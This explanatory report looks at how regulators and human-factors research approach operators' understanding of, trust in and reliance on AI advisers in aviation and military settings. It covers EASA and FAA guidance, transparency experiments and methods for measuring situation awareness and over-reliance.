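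NPA 2025-07 (a Notice of Proposed Amendment) would turn much of this approach into detailed specifications. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (AIN, 2025) reports a three-month comment period and lists AI assurance, human factors and ethics among the subjects. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and is deliberately general, and EASA told Halldale that a second proposal will connect it to existing aviation regulations. Until then, the maker of a runway detector will not know which specifications apply to the detector. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 10 September 2026) still described the agency as moving towards such sector-specific requirements. EASA's published terms of reference for this work also list the regulations on aircrew and on controller licensing, so the changes may affect training as well as equipment.

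The first version of the framework would limit how safety-critical an AI system may be and prohibit models from learning during operation. Developers would retrain them offline and introduce each new version through a controlled change, so a pilot's understanding of the system could not go out of date mid-flight. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers, and it warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority. That position is hard to reconcile with Level 2, where systems act automatically under human oversight.

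Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper extends the guidance to Level 3 AI, to reinforcement learning, and to symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge. EASA (2026) says Level 3 could make possible operations in which the user is remote or absent. For those operations, showing that a pilot understands the system would no longer be enough, or even possible.

The EU's AI Act affects aviation indirectly. As adopted in 2024, Article 2 of the Act exempts high-risk AI in products covered by certain existing safety laws, including civil aviation law, from most of the Act's direct requirements. Article 108 instead amends the EU's basic aviation law, Regulation 2018/1139, so that lawmakers drafting aviation rules for AI safety components must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems in Chapter III, Section 2. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to that section.

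One of those requirements, Article 14, says that the people who oversee a system should be able to understand its capacities and limitations and stay aware of automation bias, which the US military's manual does not mention. Aviation authorities must take Article 14 into account but need not copy it, so its effect in practice will depend on the final aviation rules.

### The FAA's position

The FAA's 2024 AI safety roadmap distinguishes learned AI, which finishes training before it enters service and then keeps its parameters fixed, from learning AI, which continues to change in use. The FAA can assess a learned system before approval because the version it assesses is the one used in service. A learning system might behave differently a month later, so its assurance would have to continue during operation. If a manufacturer retrains the runway detector and sends airlines an update, each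 version still counts as learned, but the approved design has changed.

Fixing a model's parameters helps the pilot less than it helps the certifying engineer. The model always produces the same outline from the same image, but a camera almost never records exactly the same image twice.

The roadmap also warns against personifying AI and treats it as a tool for which people remain responsible, whereas EASA writes about teammates and collaboration. This difference is partly one of vocabulary, because EASA also tries to avoid personification and prefers "situation representation" to "situation awareness" when it describes a machine.

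The roadmap is a plan and adds no requirements. An applicant for approval of a large aeroplane still works from 14 CFR 25.1302, the other existing rules and whatever the FAA agrees for the project. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) lists in its references later human-factors guidance, from 2025, on integrating AI and ML in "FAA systems". The guidance's title suggests that it concerns the systems the agency runs, such as air traffic equipment, more than the products it certifies.

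### What the maker of a runway detector would have to demonstrate

A manufacturer seeking approval for the runway detector would first have to define what the pilot does with the outline. If the software only marks the runway, Level 1A is plausible. If it also recommends breaking off the approach, it belongs at Level 1B, and if it configures the aircraft by itself, it belongs at Level 2A. Pilots may treat the outline's disappearance as a recommendation to break off the approach, whatever the manual says, so the applicant should observe how pilots use the outline before claiming Level 1A.

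Next, the applicant has to show that pilots correctly interpret everything the display can show. An invented design might have four states:

| Display | What the pilot has to know |
|---|---|
| Solid outline | The software has found what it takes for a runway, which could still be a taxiway |
| Dashed outline | Confidence is low, so the pilot must confirm the runway by other means |
| No outline, amber warning | The image is outside the ODD, and the pilot follows the procedure for flying without the aid |
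| No outline, no warning | The software has found no runway, which does not prove that none is there |

The applicant also has to show that pilots have time to respond. In the earlier example, the pilot had about eight seconds to deal with a wrong outline. If the software waits two seconds before warning, to keep the warning from flickering, about six seconds remain. That is enough for a pilot who needs four seconds to notice, check and choose. If the warning included a sentence of explanation that took three seconds to read, the same pilot would need seven seconds and respond too late. The explanation therefore belongs in training, and the display should show only what the pilot must act on.

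The hardest part concerns wrong outlines that trigger no warning. If the detector marks the wrong surface on a share w of approaches, the monitoring catches a share m of these errors, and pilots catch a share c of the rest, then

share of approaches on which the pilot follows a wrong outline = w(1 − m)(1 − c)

Suppose w is 1 in 10,000 and m is 90%, so that an unflagged error occurs once in 100,000 approaches. If the safety assessment allows an uncaught error once in 10 million approaches, pilots have to catch 99% of the unflagged errors. If they catch only 90%, the risk is ten times too high. A pilot who flies 500 approaches a year would meet an unflagged error once every 200 years on average, so pilots cannot learn to expect these errors from experience on the job and may well stop checking for them.

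Since the guidance says crew error can't be predicted numerically, the applicant can't just write 99% into the calculation. It could try to show in a simulator that pilots notice a wrong outline, even with the distractions and secondary warnings that Boeing left out of its tests of the 737 MAX software. It could also make safety depend less on the pilot, for example by checking the outline against the aircraft's satellite position and a runway database, or by restricting the aid to weather in which the pilot can see the runway early. In its 2026 paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. The role is probably unrealistic if pilots must catch nearly every instance of an error they almost never see.

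Under EXP-09, the applicant must also provide a way to record what the system does after approval and how the user interacts with it. Those recordings could show whether airline pilots continue to look outside when the outline is solid, as the pilots in the trials did.

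## Building operator understanding through displays, explanations and training

Neither the US military's manual nor EASA's guidance prescribes a particular display or course, so the design team has to decide which facts operators will read from the screen during the job and which they will learn beforehand. A screen can give information about the current case, such as a low score for a particular vehicle, but reading it takes time. Training takes no time during the job, but it can cover only general patterns, and operators forget some of them.

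### Four kinds of information on a display

Human-factors researchers call a system transparent when its display lets operators see what it is doing and why. Many of their experiments use the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. The model's first level covers the system's goals and current actions, the second its reasons, and the third the results it expects. Designers often add how uncertain the system is. If the vehicle classifier labels a crane truck as an armoured vehicle, the analyst might see the following:

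| Kind of information | What the analyst sees | How it could help with this error |
|---|---|---|
| What the system is doing | A box and the label "armoured vehicle" | Not at all, unless the analyst recognises a crane truck |
| Why | Shading over the crane's boom, which did most to raise the score | The analyst may realise that the software has treated the boom like a gun |
| How sure it is | 92% | Very little, because the score is high |
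| What it expects next | The truck's predicted path and the time until it reaches a wood | It shows how long the analyst has to check |

The displayed reason is the only clue to the error, and an analyst must be able to tell a boom from a gun to use it. With a learned model, the shading that shows the reason is itself an estimate, because the fitted formula contains no list of reasons to display. The main experiments on uncrewed vehicles used scripted software that displayed its actual calculation, so they may overstate how much an explanation of a learned model would help.

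### Choosing uncrewed vehicles with a fallible adviser

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, had participants direct a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles through a computer. For each mission, software recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight, the recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent, so a participant who accepted every recommendation would have chosen correctly in five of eight.

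Performance and trust rose with transparency, but workload and response time did not. Explanations were well suited to exposing these errors because participants could compare the software's reasons with information it had not used. An analyst who knows about an evacuation convoy has the same advantage, but loses it when the classifier misreads an image that the analyst also finds unclear.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, reported separately how often people accepted right advice and how often they rejected wrong advice. In their experiment, 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions, with at most 25 seconds per choice. They had to weigh travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery, and allow for conditions such as rain on the route. Software called the Recommender proposed one vehicle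 and was right 75% of the time.

A plain display showed how much weight the Recommender gave to each criterion. A fuller display added bar charts of its scores for both vehicles and the conditions it had counted. Every participant used each display for 100 missions. About half also saw a confidence label with each proposal; the results for the other half were:

| | Plain display | Fuller display |
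|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s |

Of 100 proposals, 75 were right and 25 wrong. Participants made about 82 correct choices with the plain display (0.85 × 75 + 0.72 × 25) and about 87 with the fuller display (0.91 × 75 + 0.73 × 25). Nearly all of the gain came from participants accepting more of the right proposals. They accepted about seven wrong ones with either display.

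The same group had chosen correctly 84% of the time in 20 practice missions without the Recommender. The comparison is rough because practice came first, but it suggests that advice on the plain display did not improve their choices. With the fuller display, they did slightly better than they had alone.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, which pooled six experiments with this or a very similar task. Fuller displays made people faster and more accurate on average and reduced their perceived workload. The displays also made people more inclined to agree with the software, but no better at rejecting wrong advice. The pattern may extend beyond this task. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a paper on automation compliance, summarises a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency improved accuracy by a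 large amount and speed by a medium amount, but also made people depend more on the automation.

A team can try to avoid clutter by letting operators open the explanation when they want it. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, and found that having the choice did not improve accuracy. Participants opened the fuller display on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. About one in six never opened it in the first experiment, and about one in four in the second. Participants in the first experiment opened it more often for missions they considered difficult, but not for missions where a mistake would cost them more money. Using an optional explanation depends on the operator suspecting a problem, and an analyst has little reason to suspect one when the system gives a crane truck a high-confidence label.

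### Showing how sure the system is

In the 2024 experiment, the confidence labels were calibrated. In every 100 missions, the Recommender used the label "highly confident" 50 times and was right in 45 of them, and used "somewhat confident" 50 times and was right in 30. Participants learned in training that the labels meant the Recommender was right 90% and 60% of the time.

Participants who saw the confidence labels were more willing to agree with the Recommender when it was highly confident. They accepted 91% of its right proposals and rejected 64% of its wrong ones, compared with 87% and 74% when it was somewhat confident. But the labels did not make them better at telling right proposals from wrong ones, and they were no more accurate overall than the group without labels.

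Human judgement also helped on the 50 "somewhat confident" missions, where participants made about 0.87 × 30 + 0.74 × 20 = 41 correct choices, compared with 30 if they had accepted every proposal. On the 50 "highly confident" missions they made about 0.91 × 45 + 0.64 × 5 = 44, compared with 45 for accepting everything. If all errors were equally serious, operators should spend their time on the doubtful cases. For an analyst who reports possible targets, however, the wrong proposals labelled "highly confident" may be the ones that lead to a strike, and participants accepted more than a third of those.

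Confidence information may be more useful to people who, unlike these students, cannot work out the answer themselves. In an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter, described by Tatasciore and colleagues, pilots used an aid for decisions about ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But many said they always disagreed with low-confidence advice, so they also rejected it when it was right, which at a confidence of 60% would be more often than not.

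Two experiments with interfaces based on the transparency model give further reason to measure decisions as well as opinions. In *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) found that adding uncertainty information to a display did not increase trust further. In the usability study *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), showing uncertainty seemed to make the interface less usable, although performance improved. A team that chose displays by asking operators which they liked might discard a useful one.

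### Other tasks and trained operators

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments in safety-critical fields, about half of them military. The benefit depended on what people had to do:

- In six experiments, participants judged proposals. Transparency mostly helped them accept right ones and reject wrong ones, without adding workload, but its effect on response time varied. In a simulated air traffic task, it also reduced the number of conflicts between aircraft.
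- In five, they supervised a system and took over when necessary. Most of these results were also favourable.
- In six, they only watched. The results showed no clear benefit, partly because few of these experiments measured performance.

The improved rejection of wrong proposals conflicts with the findings of Tatasciore and colleagues. The kind of error may partly explain the difference, since Mercado's participants could identify wrong plans from outside information, while the students had to find mistakes in a calculation.

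Twelve of the 17 experiments used students or other people without expertise in the task. Three of the others tested licensed nuclear plant operators, and their results suggest that the position of an explanation matters. In the first two, the control room screens showed automatic activity next to the component concerned, and operators responded faster and reported less workload. In the third, separate screens showed what a plant-wide automatic system was doing. Operators gained nothing from these screens and detected fewer deviations in the plant, perhaps because the screens drew their attention away from the plant. For the drone analyst, these results favour marking the vehicle on the screen over listing reasons in a panel at the edge.

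In another test with professionals, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings (*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*). A related dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected situation awareness and task performance in this setting, but not workload.

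MAHALO, a European research project that ended in 2022, studied how air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden responded to advice from machine learning. In its simulations, software proposed course changes for aircraft that would otherwise come too close together. The researchers varied how much the display explained and how closely a proposal matched the controller's own way of solving such conflicts. Some proposals followed the individual controller's earlier solutions, while others followed the group's typical solution or a calculated optimum. Neither a closer match nor more explanation consistently improved controllers' responses.

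van de Merwe and colleagues cite other research in which people accepted advice more readily when it resembled their own reasoning. That is useful for getting controllers to adopt a good tool, but it provides a weak check on errors. Software that imitates a controller's habits will tend to agree with the controller's mistakes.

### Why a reason can make wrong advice convincing

The fuller display in the student experiments contained the evidence needed to catch each error. If the Recommender had overlooked rain on a route, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not above the bar in its chart. A participant had to compare the two to notice the error. Anyone who read only the chart saw a consistent calculation that led to the recommended vehicle, because the error had affected both.

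More explanation can therefore give people less reason to look at the original evidence. In one experiment reviewed by van de Merwe and colleagues, airline pilots checked proposed diversions less when the display was more transparent. In an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, cited by Tatasciore and colleagues, participants with more transparent displays rejected less of the wrong advice and were worse at telling it from correct advice.

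One remedy is to make checking an explanation easier than doing the task. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) gave people mazes and an AI that suggested the way out. In difficult mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance when they were easy to check. For the classifier, this might mean showing the vehicle's image beside typical images for the two most likely labels, because an analyst can compare three images faster than they can interpret a written description of the turret.

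Another approach is to make operators think before they see the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary explanations with designs that made people wait for the advice, ask for it or decide for themselves first. These designs reduced over-reliance, but people rated the most effective ones lowest. Deciding first offers only partial protection. Participants in the nine-country aircraft identification task also answered before seeing the advice, and some still switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

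Designers can also tell operators when to be suspicious. In an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, which Tatasciore and colleagues describe, participants learned before each block of missions how reliable the software would be. A fuller display helped them reject wrong advice when reliability was low, but not when it was high. Fielded systems will usually be reliable, so the classifier's screen could show a warning such as "snow: labels often wrong" when a check is most likely to catch an error.

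### Practising with failures

Operators also need practice using explanations. In the second experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues on letting people choose, the fuller display made no difference in the first 50 missions. It improved participants' ability to tell right advice from wrong only in the last 50. A team that tested such a display after only a short briefing might wrongly conclude that it was useless.

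Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, tested whether training should include automation failures. The 24 participants managed a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Some encountered wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that the aid could be wrong. The researchers measured how much of the relevant information each person looked at before following the aid's advice.

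Trainees who had experienced failures checked more, but still incompletely. People who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked the least. The experiment supports showing trainees failures as well as describing them. However, 24 participants are too few to establish how much such training reduces how often people accept errors, and the test came soon after the training.

A random selection of training images may contain too few errors for trainees to learn to recognise them. In the earlier snow example, the classifier mislabelled 58 of 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them in snow, so a course of 200 randomly chosen images would contain about 12 errors, only four of them in snow. An instructor can add more errors, but if half the labels in the course are wrong, trainees may come to distrust a classifier that is right 94% of the time. A second phase with errors at their normal rate could correct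 that impression and let the instructor see whether trainees keep checking when errors are rare.

The same set of images should include snow scenes with correct labels. Otherwise trainees may learn to reject every label in snow, as the pilots in the icing study did with low-confidence advice.

### What pilots learned from automatic control

The US Air Force has studied operators who became familiar with an automatic system in service. Since 2014 it has equipped F-16 fighters with an automatic ground collision avoidance system. The software compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot doesn't react, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. It follows written rules and contains no machine learning.

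Lyons and colleagues (2016) surveyed F-16 pilots about their trust in Auto-GCAS, and Ho and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed pilots during its first years in service. Pilots generally trusted the system. Their trust grew with its performance and reputation, including stories of pilots it had saved, and fell when it interfered with flying or activated unnecessarily. The pilot's display also has symbols that move toward each other as an automatic pull-up approaches, which makes the pull-up easier to anticipate.

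These studies measured attitudes, so they don't show how accurately pilots could predict what the system would do. The pilots also got better feedback than the drone analyst does. When the aircraft pulls up, a pilot can usually tell at once whether the ground was dangerously close and the system was right, whereas an analyst who reports an armoured vehicle may never find out whether the report was correct.

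DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, worked with the Air Force Test Pilot School to fly learned controllers in the X-62A, an F-16 modified for testing. The controllers first flew the aircraft in December 2022, and in 2023 they flew it in simulated dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots in the X-62A could take control, but according to DARPA they did not have to during the dogfights. This is evidence about the controllers and the safety limits around them, not about whether the safety pilots could have foreseen a bad manoeuvre.

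DARPA designed other flights in the same programme to study pilots' trust. In an L-29 training jet, a safety pilot in the front seat moved the controls as the software directed. The pilot in the rear seat carried out other tasks while an AI appeared to fly the aircraft. Sensors recorded the rear pilot's physical responses, such as where the pilot looked. Published accounts of the X-62A cover flight safety in more detail than what pilots learned to predict. Pilots had little opportunity to become familiar with a fixed system, because developers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights.

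### Explanation or long experience

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that operators' understanding of opaque systems should rest on familiarity gained by working with them rather than on transparency. Operators would become "handlers", like soldiers who work with dogs. Wood expects military AI to become harder to explain as it becomes more capable, but points out that people trust other people without being able to inspect their minds, and that a dog handler can sense when a dog is likely to misbehave without knowing exactly why.

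Future handlers would be present while developers train the system. They would study its data and mistakes, and try to trick it. In the field, a handler would decide whether conditions were safe enough to use the system and would be responsible for the result. Afterwards, the handler would help repair the system and have a say in retraining it.

Wood acknowledges that the comparison with animals fails in several ways. Many platforms running the same software can all make the same mistake, whereas a frightened dog's mistake is limited to that dog. A software error may also point to a wider fault, such as bad training data. Soldiers can also become too attached to machines that are meant to be expendable. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

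The proposal rests on philosophical argument rather than experiment, but part of it agrees with the training evidence. Trying to make the system fail resembles the training that made Bahner's participants check more. It also lets handlers compare the system's output with the right answer, which is often unavailable in the field. If developers test the classifier on 10,000 labelled images and it gets 94% right, a handler can study 600 errors whose true labels are known.

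Experience on the job alone would teach analysts much less. Suppose one type of error affects one vehicle in 2,000. An analyst who sees 200 vehicles a shift encounters it about once in ten shifts. If the unit later learns the true identity of only one vehicle in 20, the analyst discovers such an error about once in 200 shifts. Meanwhile, thousands of apparently correct labels may strengthen the analyst's confidence.

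A handler's intuition about a system also depends on warning signs. A dog may stiffen or hesitate before it misbehaves, but a brittle classifier may fail without warning. Wood concedes that familiarity does not automatically make behaviour predictable and that some technical knowledge is necessary. Better understanding also does not guarantee better results. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, cite a simulated search-and-rescue experiment in which structured learning with a robot improved people's understanding of it but not necessarily the team's performance.

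Explanations are most useful when operators have time to compare them with independent evidence. Familiarity with the system is more useful when operators must act before they could read an explanation, provided that the system fails in situations they can recognise. The two can also support each other. Wood accepts that explanations may help an experienced handler, but warns that they could create false security and dull the handler's intuition. Experience with one version of a model may lose its value when developers retrain it.

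### Choosing by time and cost of error

An explanation is usable only if the operator can read it, check it and still act in time. The pilot in the runway example had no time to read even a sentence, but the students choosing uncrewed vehicles took 11 or 12 seconds to make a correct decision and could use a chart. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, transparency did not make up for the accuracy lost under severe time pressure in earlier experiments.

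The more serious the consequences of an error, the more protection the operator needs against accepting wrong advice. No experiment has compared all these designs at every combination of available time and error severity, so the following guide is an inference from separate findings. Its time limits are approximate.

| Time to decide | Error is cheap or easy to reverse | Error is costly or irreversible |
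|---|---|---|
| Under 10 seconds | Show the output and a simple warning for known bad conditions. Train operators on the common errors. | Give each warning one rehearsed response. Do not depend on the operator to catch unflagged errors: add an independent automatic check or restrict the use. |
| 10 seconds to a minute | Add a confidence grade, and have operators spend their time on doubtful cases. | Put the reason next to the original evidence, so that checking is quick. Practise with failures, including confident ones. |
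| Several minutes or more | Offer reasons on request. | Have the operator judge the evidence before seeing the advice. Require a second source whose errors are independent of the system's. |

One analyst may need several of these designs in the same shift. The analyst needs only the label and a confidence grade to decide whether to keep the drone on a truck for another minute. If the analyst wants to report the truck as a possible target, the software could hide its label until the analyst has said what they see. If the truck will reach the wood before the analyst can do that, the analyst should not report it, because the rule forbids reporting a target on the label alone.

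## Measuring understanding, trust and reliance

A team that has chosen a display and a training course still has to find out whether analysts understand the classifier and use it well. The team can test what analysts know, check what they notice during a shift, ask how much they trust the classifier, and record what they do with its labels. A good result on one of these measures does not guarantee a good result on another. West Point cadets, for example, resisted wrong advice better than the public did, despite reporting similar trust in AI.

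### Knowledge tests and prediction tests

In a knowledge test, analysts answer questions about facts they should know, such as which vehicle types the training set lacked or what an "unknown" label can mean. The test costs little and shows which part of the course failed. But an analyst who can write down that snow makes labels unreliable may not think of it when a truck is crossing a partly snow-covered field and a commander wants an answer.

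In a prediction test, the operator says what the system will do before seeing it do so. For example, the tester plays a clip with the classifier's label hidden, the analyst predicts the label, and the tester then reveals it. This test comes closest to the US manual's requirement to evaluate whether users can predict the system's actions. In *Developing AI Trust*, a paper for the US test community, Razin and Alexander (2024) see strong evidence that people who can predict how a system will behave over time also have better-calibrated trust in its abilities.

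A prediction test should include many clips that the classifier gets wrong and score them separately. If the classifier is right on 94% of randomly chosen clips, an analyst who recognises every vehicle can predict the classifier's label 94% of the time by naming what they see, without knowing anything about the classifier. Suppose the test has 30 clips that the classifier gets wrong and 30 that it gets right. An analyst who foresees 12 of the 30 errors, but also expects errors in 6 of the other 30 clips, has learned something about where the classifier fails. If the analyst expected errors in 12 of those other clips too, they would have learned to expect errors but not to tell where they occur. The clips must also be new to the analyst, or the test may measure memory.

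An analyst who predicts well in the test may still accept wrong labels on the job. In the test, the analyst has time and sees the vehicle without a label, but on shift the label is already there and may influence what the analyst sees.

### Situation awareness

System requirements often call for better situation awareness, but *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) points out that operational testers have no single standard way to measure it. Two established methods use questions to which the tester knows the answers.

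In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the tester freezes a simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks a few questions. If an analyst is watching video of vehicles that a classifier has labelled, the tester might ask where the vehicles labelled as armoured were, which of them were on ground where the classifier performs poorly, and which would have reached a particular wood first. The tester then compares the answers with the simulation's record.

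SAGAT shows what the analyst had in mind when the task was frozen, but an analyst who normally looks up a detail on the screen may seem unaware of it once the screen is blank. The freezes also interrupt the work, and analysts who expect them may start memorising positions. SAGAT cannot be used in a real flight because the flight cannot be paused for questions.

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the task keeps running and the screens stay on. The tester signals that a question is waiting, the analyst says when they are ready, and the tester asks the question and times the answer. An analyst who has been following a truck might take two seconds to say where it is heading, while one who has to search for it might take seven. The time between the signal and the analyst saying they are ready gives a rough idea of how busy they are.

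However, each question adds to the analyst's work and can change what it is meant to measure. For example, asking "Is the second truck still on the road?" may remind the analyst of a truck they had forgotten. Analysts may also put off answering when they are very busy, so the tester learns least about those moments.

Having operators rate their own awareness after a run is easier, but it measures only perceived awareness. An analyst who never noticed a bus that had no box drawn around it has no reason to give a low rating. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed they were watching a missile, and would probably have rated their awareness highly just before they fired. Self-ratings are still worth collecting alongside SAGAT or SPAM, because comparing the two identifies analysts who feel well informed but answer wrongly, and these analysts are unlikely to ask for help.

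Researchers have also argued about whether situation awareness and workload are scientific concepts or everyday ideas with technical names. de Winter (2014), in *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX*, suggests that they lie towards the "operational" end of a range, where a score's meaning comes largely from the procedure used to produce it. On that view, a team can soundly report that analysts answered 14 of 20 freeze questions correctly, but reporting this as "situation awareness was 70%" overstates the result. A team can compare two displays if it used the same questions for both, but it cannot compare a SAGAT score with a SPAM score.

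### What a trust questionnaire can tell a test team

The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) is a nine-item questionnaire developed at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon. Operators rate their agreement with each statement on a seven-point scale. Four statements concern understanding, such as whether the operator understands the system's limitations, and five concern performance, such as whether the system behaves consistently. The tester averages each group separately. *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022) explains that researchers could previously learn about trust only by watching how much people relied on a system.

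The understanding score is again a self-rating. An analyst who rates their own understanding at 6.5 out of 7 but then foresees none of the classifier's errors does not understand its limits. TOAST was validated with military-affiliated and civilian samples by checking that its scores predicted scores on related concepts. This supports using it to measure attitudes, but does not show that it can identify which analysts will accept a wrong label.

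Razin and Alexander count over 60 trust surveys that test teams could use, some much better validated than others. Ranes, Wilkins and colleagues reviewed measures for use in aviation medicine. They recommended 28, advised caution with 23 and rejected 6, but said that even the recommended ones needed more testing in operational settings. A widely used survey may still be flawed. In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) examined whether a popular questionnaire, published in 2000, skews answers upwards.

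Razin and Alexander recommend choosing a trust survey by its purpose. A survey with one overall score can show whether an analyst trusts the classifier, while one with several scores can help explain why. Trust changes with experience, so it is important to measure it more than once, but too many questions tire people and make their answers less useful. Short surveys therefore suit repeated use during a task, and longer ones fit better before or after it.

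A high trust score is not necessarily a good result. If the requirement is an average trust score of at least 5 out of 7, a contractor can meet it by giving operators a persuasive briefing. Razin and Alexander warn that vendors generally have an interest in maximising trust, whereas testers should find out whether operators' trust matches what the system deserves.

Testers also need to distinguish trust from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) propose a "trustworthiness metric" for the Pentagon's developmental testers, made up of checklists about how a team built the system, such as whether end users helped to write the requirements. The checklists can help plan a test, but no operator takes part in the scoring. The definition of trustworthiness they quote concerns the confidentiality,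 integrity and availability of information, which is even less relevant to the analyst's problem because a classifier could keep its data secure and still label every bus as an armoured vehicle.

People can rely on a system they do not trust. Razin and Alexander note that an overloaded operator may follow the system because they have no capacity left to do anything else. People can also trust a system without relying on it, as when an analyst trusts a label but the unit's rules require confirmation from a second sensor. To measure reliance, testers therefore have to record what operators do.

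### The reliance table

The tester needs to know whether each output in the test was right and whether the operator accepted it. The team must define acceptance beforehand. For the drone analyst, it could mean sending a recommendation that uses the label, or moving past a stretch of road that has no boxes.

Suppose one analyst completes 200 trials, in which the system is right 160 times and wrong 40 times:

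| | System right | System wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst accepts | 150 | 22 | 172 |
| Analyst rejects | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The analyst accepts 172 of 200 outputs, or 86%. This looks well matched to a system that is right 80% of the time, but the columns tell a different story:

over-reliance = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs = 22/40 = 55%

under-reliance = right outputs rejected / all right outputs = 10/160 ≈ 6%

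The analyst accepts more than half of the wrong outputs. The overall acceptance rate cannot show this because it does not depend on which outputs the analyst accepts. Someone who accepted 172 outputs at random would also have an acceptance rate of 86%, but would on average accept about 34 of the 40 wrong outputs.

If rejecting a wrong output always leads to the right answer, the analyst and the system together are right in 150 + 18 = 168 trials, or 84%, which is four percentage points better than the system alone. This is true when there are only two possible answers, such as "armoured" and "not armoured". With five labels, an analyst may correctly reject "bus" and then wrongly choose "civilian truck". If the analyst finds the right label in only half of the 18 cases, the total falls to 159, or 79.5%, just below the system's 80%.

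The table does not show whether the software changed the analyst's mind. An analyst who agrees with a label that wrongly calls a crane truck an armoured vehicle might have made the same mistake without it. To check, the tester can have analysts answer before seeing the label and again afterwards in some trials, as in the nine-country aircraft experiment. But deciding first can reduce over-reliance, so the tester should keep those trials separate from the ones that represent the normal job.

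### Separating discernment from a leaning to accept

An analyst could lower the 55% by getting better at spotting errors or by rejecting more of everything. Signal detection theory, which researchers first applied to tasks such as finding faint radar echoes, separates the two.

The theory assumes that each output gives the analyst an impression of how likely it is to be right. On average, right outputs seem more likely to be right than wrong ones do, but the two groups overlap. The analyst accepts any output whose impression is above some cut-off. The first quantity, d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the analyst can tell right outputs from wrong ones. It is the distance between the two groups' average impressions, in standard deviations. The second, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative c means that the analyst leans towards accepting.

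Let H be the share of right outputs accepted and F the share of wrong outputs accepted. The function z(p) gives the point on a standard normal curve below which a share p of the curve lies. For this analyst, H = 150/160 = 0.9375 and F = 22/40 = 0.55, so

d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 1.534 − 0.126 ≈ 1.41

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2 = −(1.534 + 0.126) / 2 = −0.83

A d′ of 0 would mean the analyst could not tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, and a d′ of 3 would mean the analyst rarely confused them. This analyst is moderately good at telling them apart and has a strong tendency to accept outputs.

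Now suppose a second analyst has attended a lecture on the dangers of AI, and a third has practised on the classifier's actual errors. Their results are invented, like the first analyst's:

| | First analyst | After the lecture | After practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, of 160 | 150 | 121 | 150 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, of 40 | 22 | 10 | 10 |
| d′ | 1.41 | 1.37 | 2.21 |
| c | −0.83 | −0.01 | −0.43 |
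| Team accuracy | 84% | 76% | 90% |

A team that measured only over-reliance would rate the lecture and the practice equally, because the second and third analysts each accepted 10 wrong outputs. But only the third has learned where the errors are. The second is no better than the first at telling right outputs from wrong ones, and has only become more suspicious, rejecting 39 right outputs as a result.

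A leaning to accept is not always a fault. When most outputs are right, a sensible operator gives them the benefit of the doubt. Under the theory's assumptions, the best cut-off is

c* = (1/d′) × ln[(share wrong × cost of accepting a wrong output) / (share right × cost of rejecting a right one)]

If both kinds of error are equally bad, the first analyst's best cut-off is ln(0.2/0.8)/1.41, or about −0.98. The analyst leans towards accepting outputs, but slightly less than would maximise accuracy. Moving to the best cut-off would still leave accuracy at about 84%, so this analyst can do better than that only by learning to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

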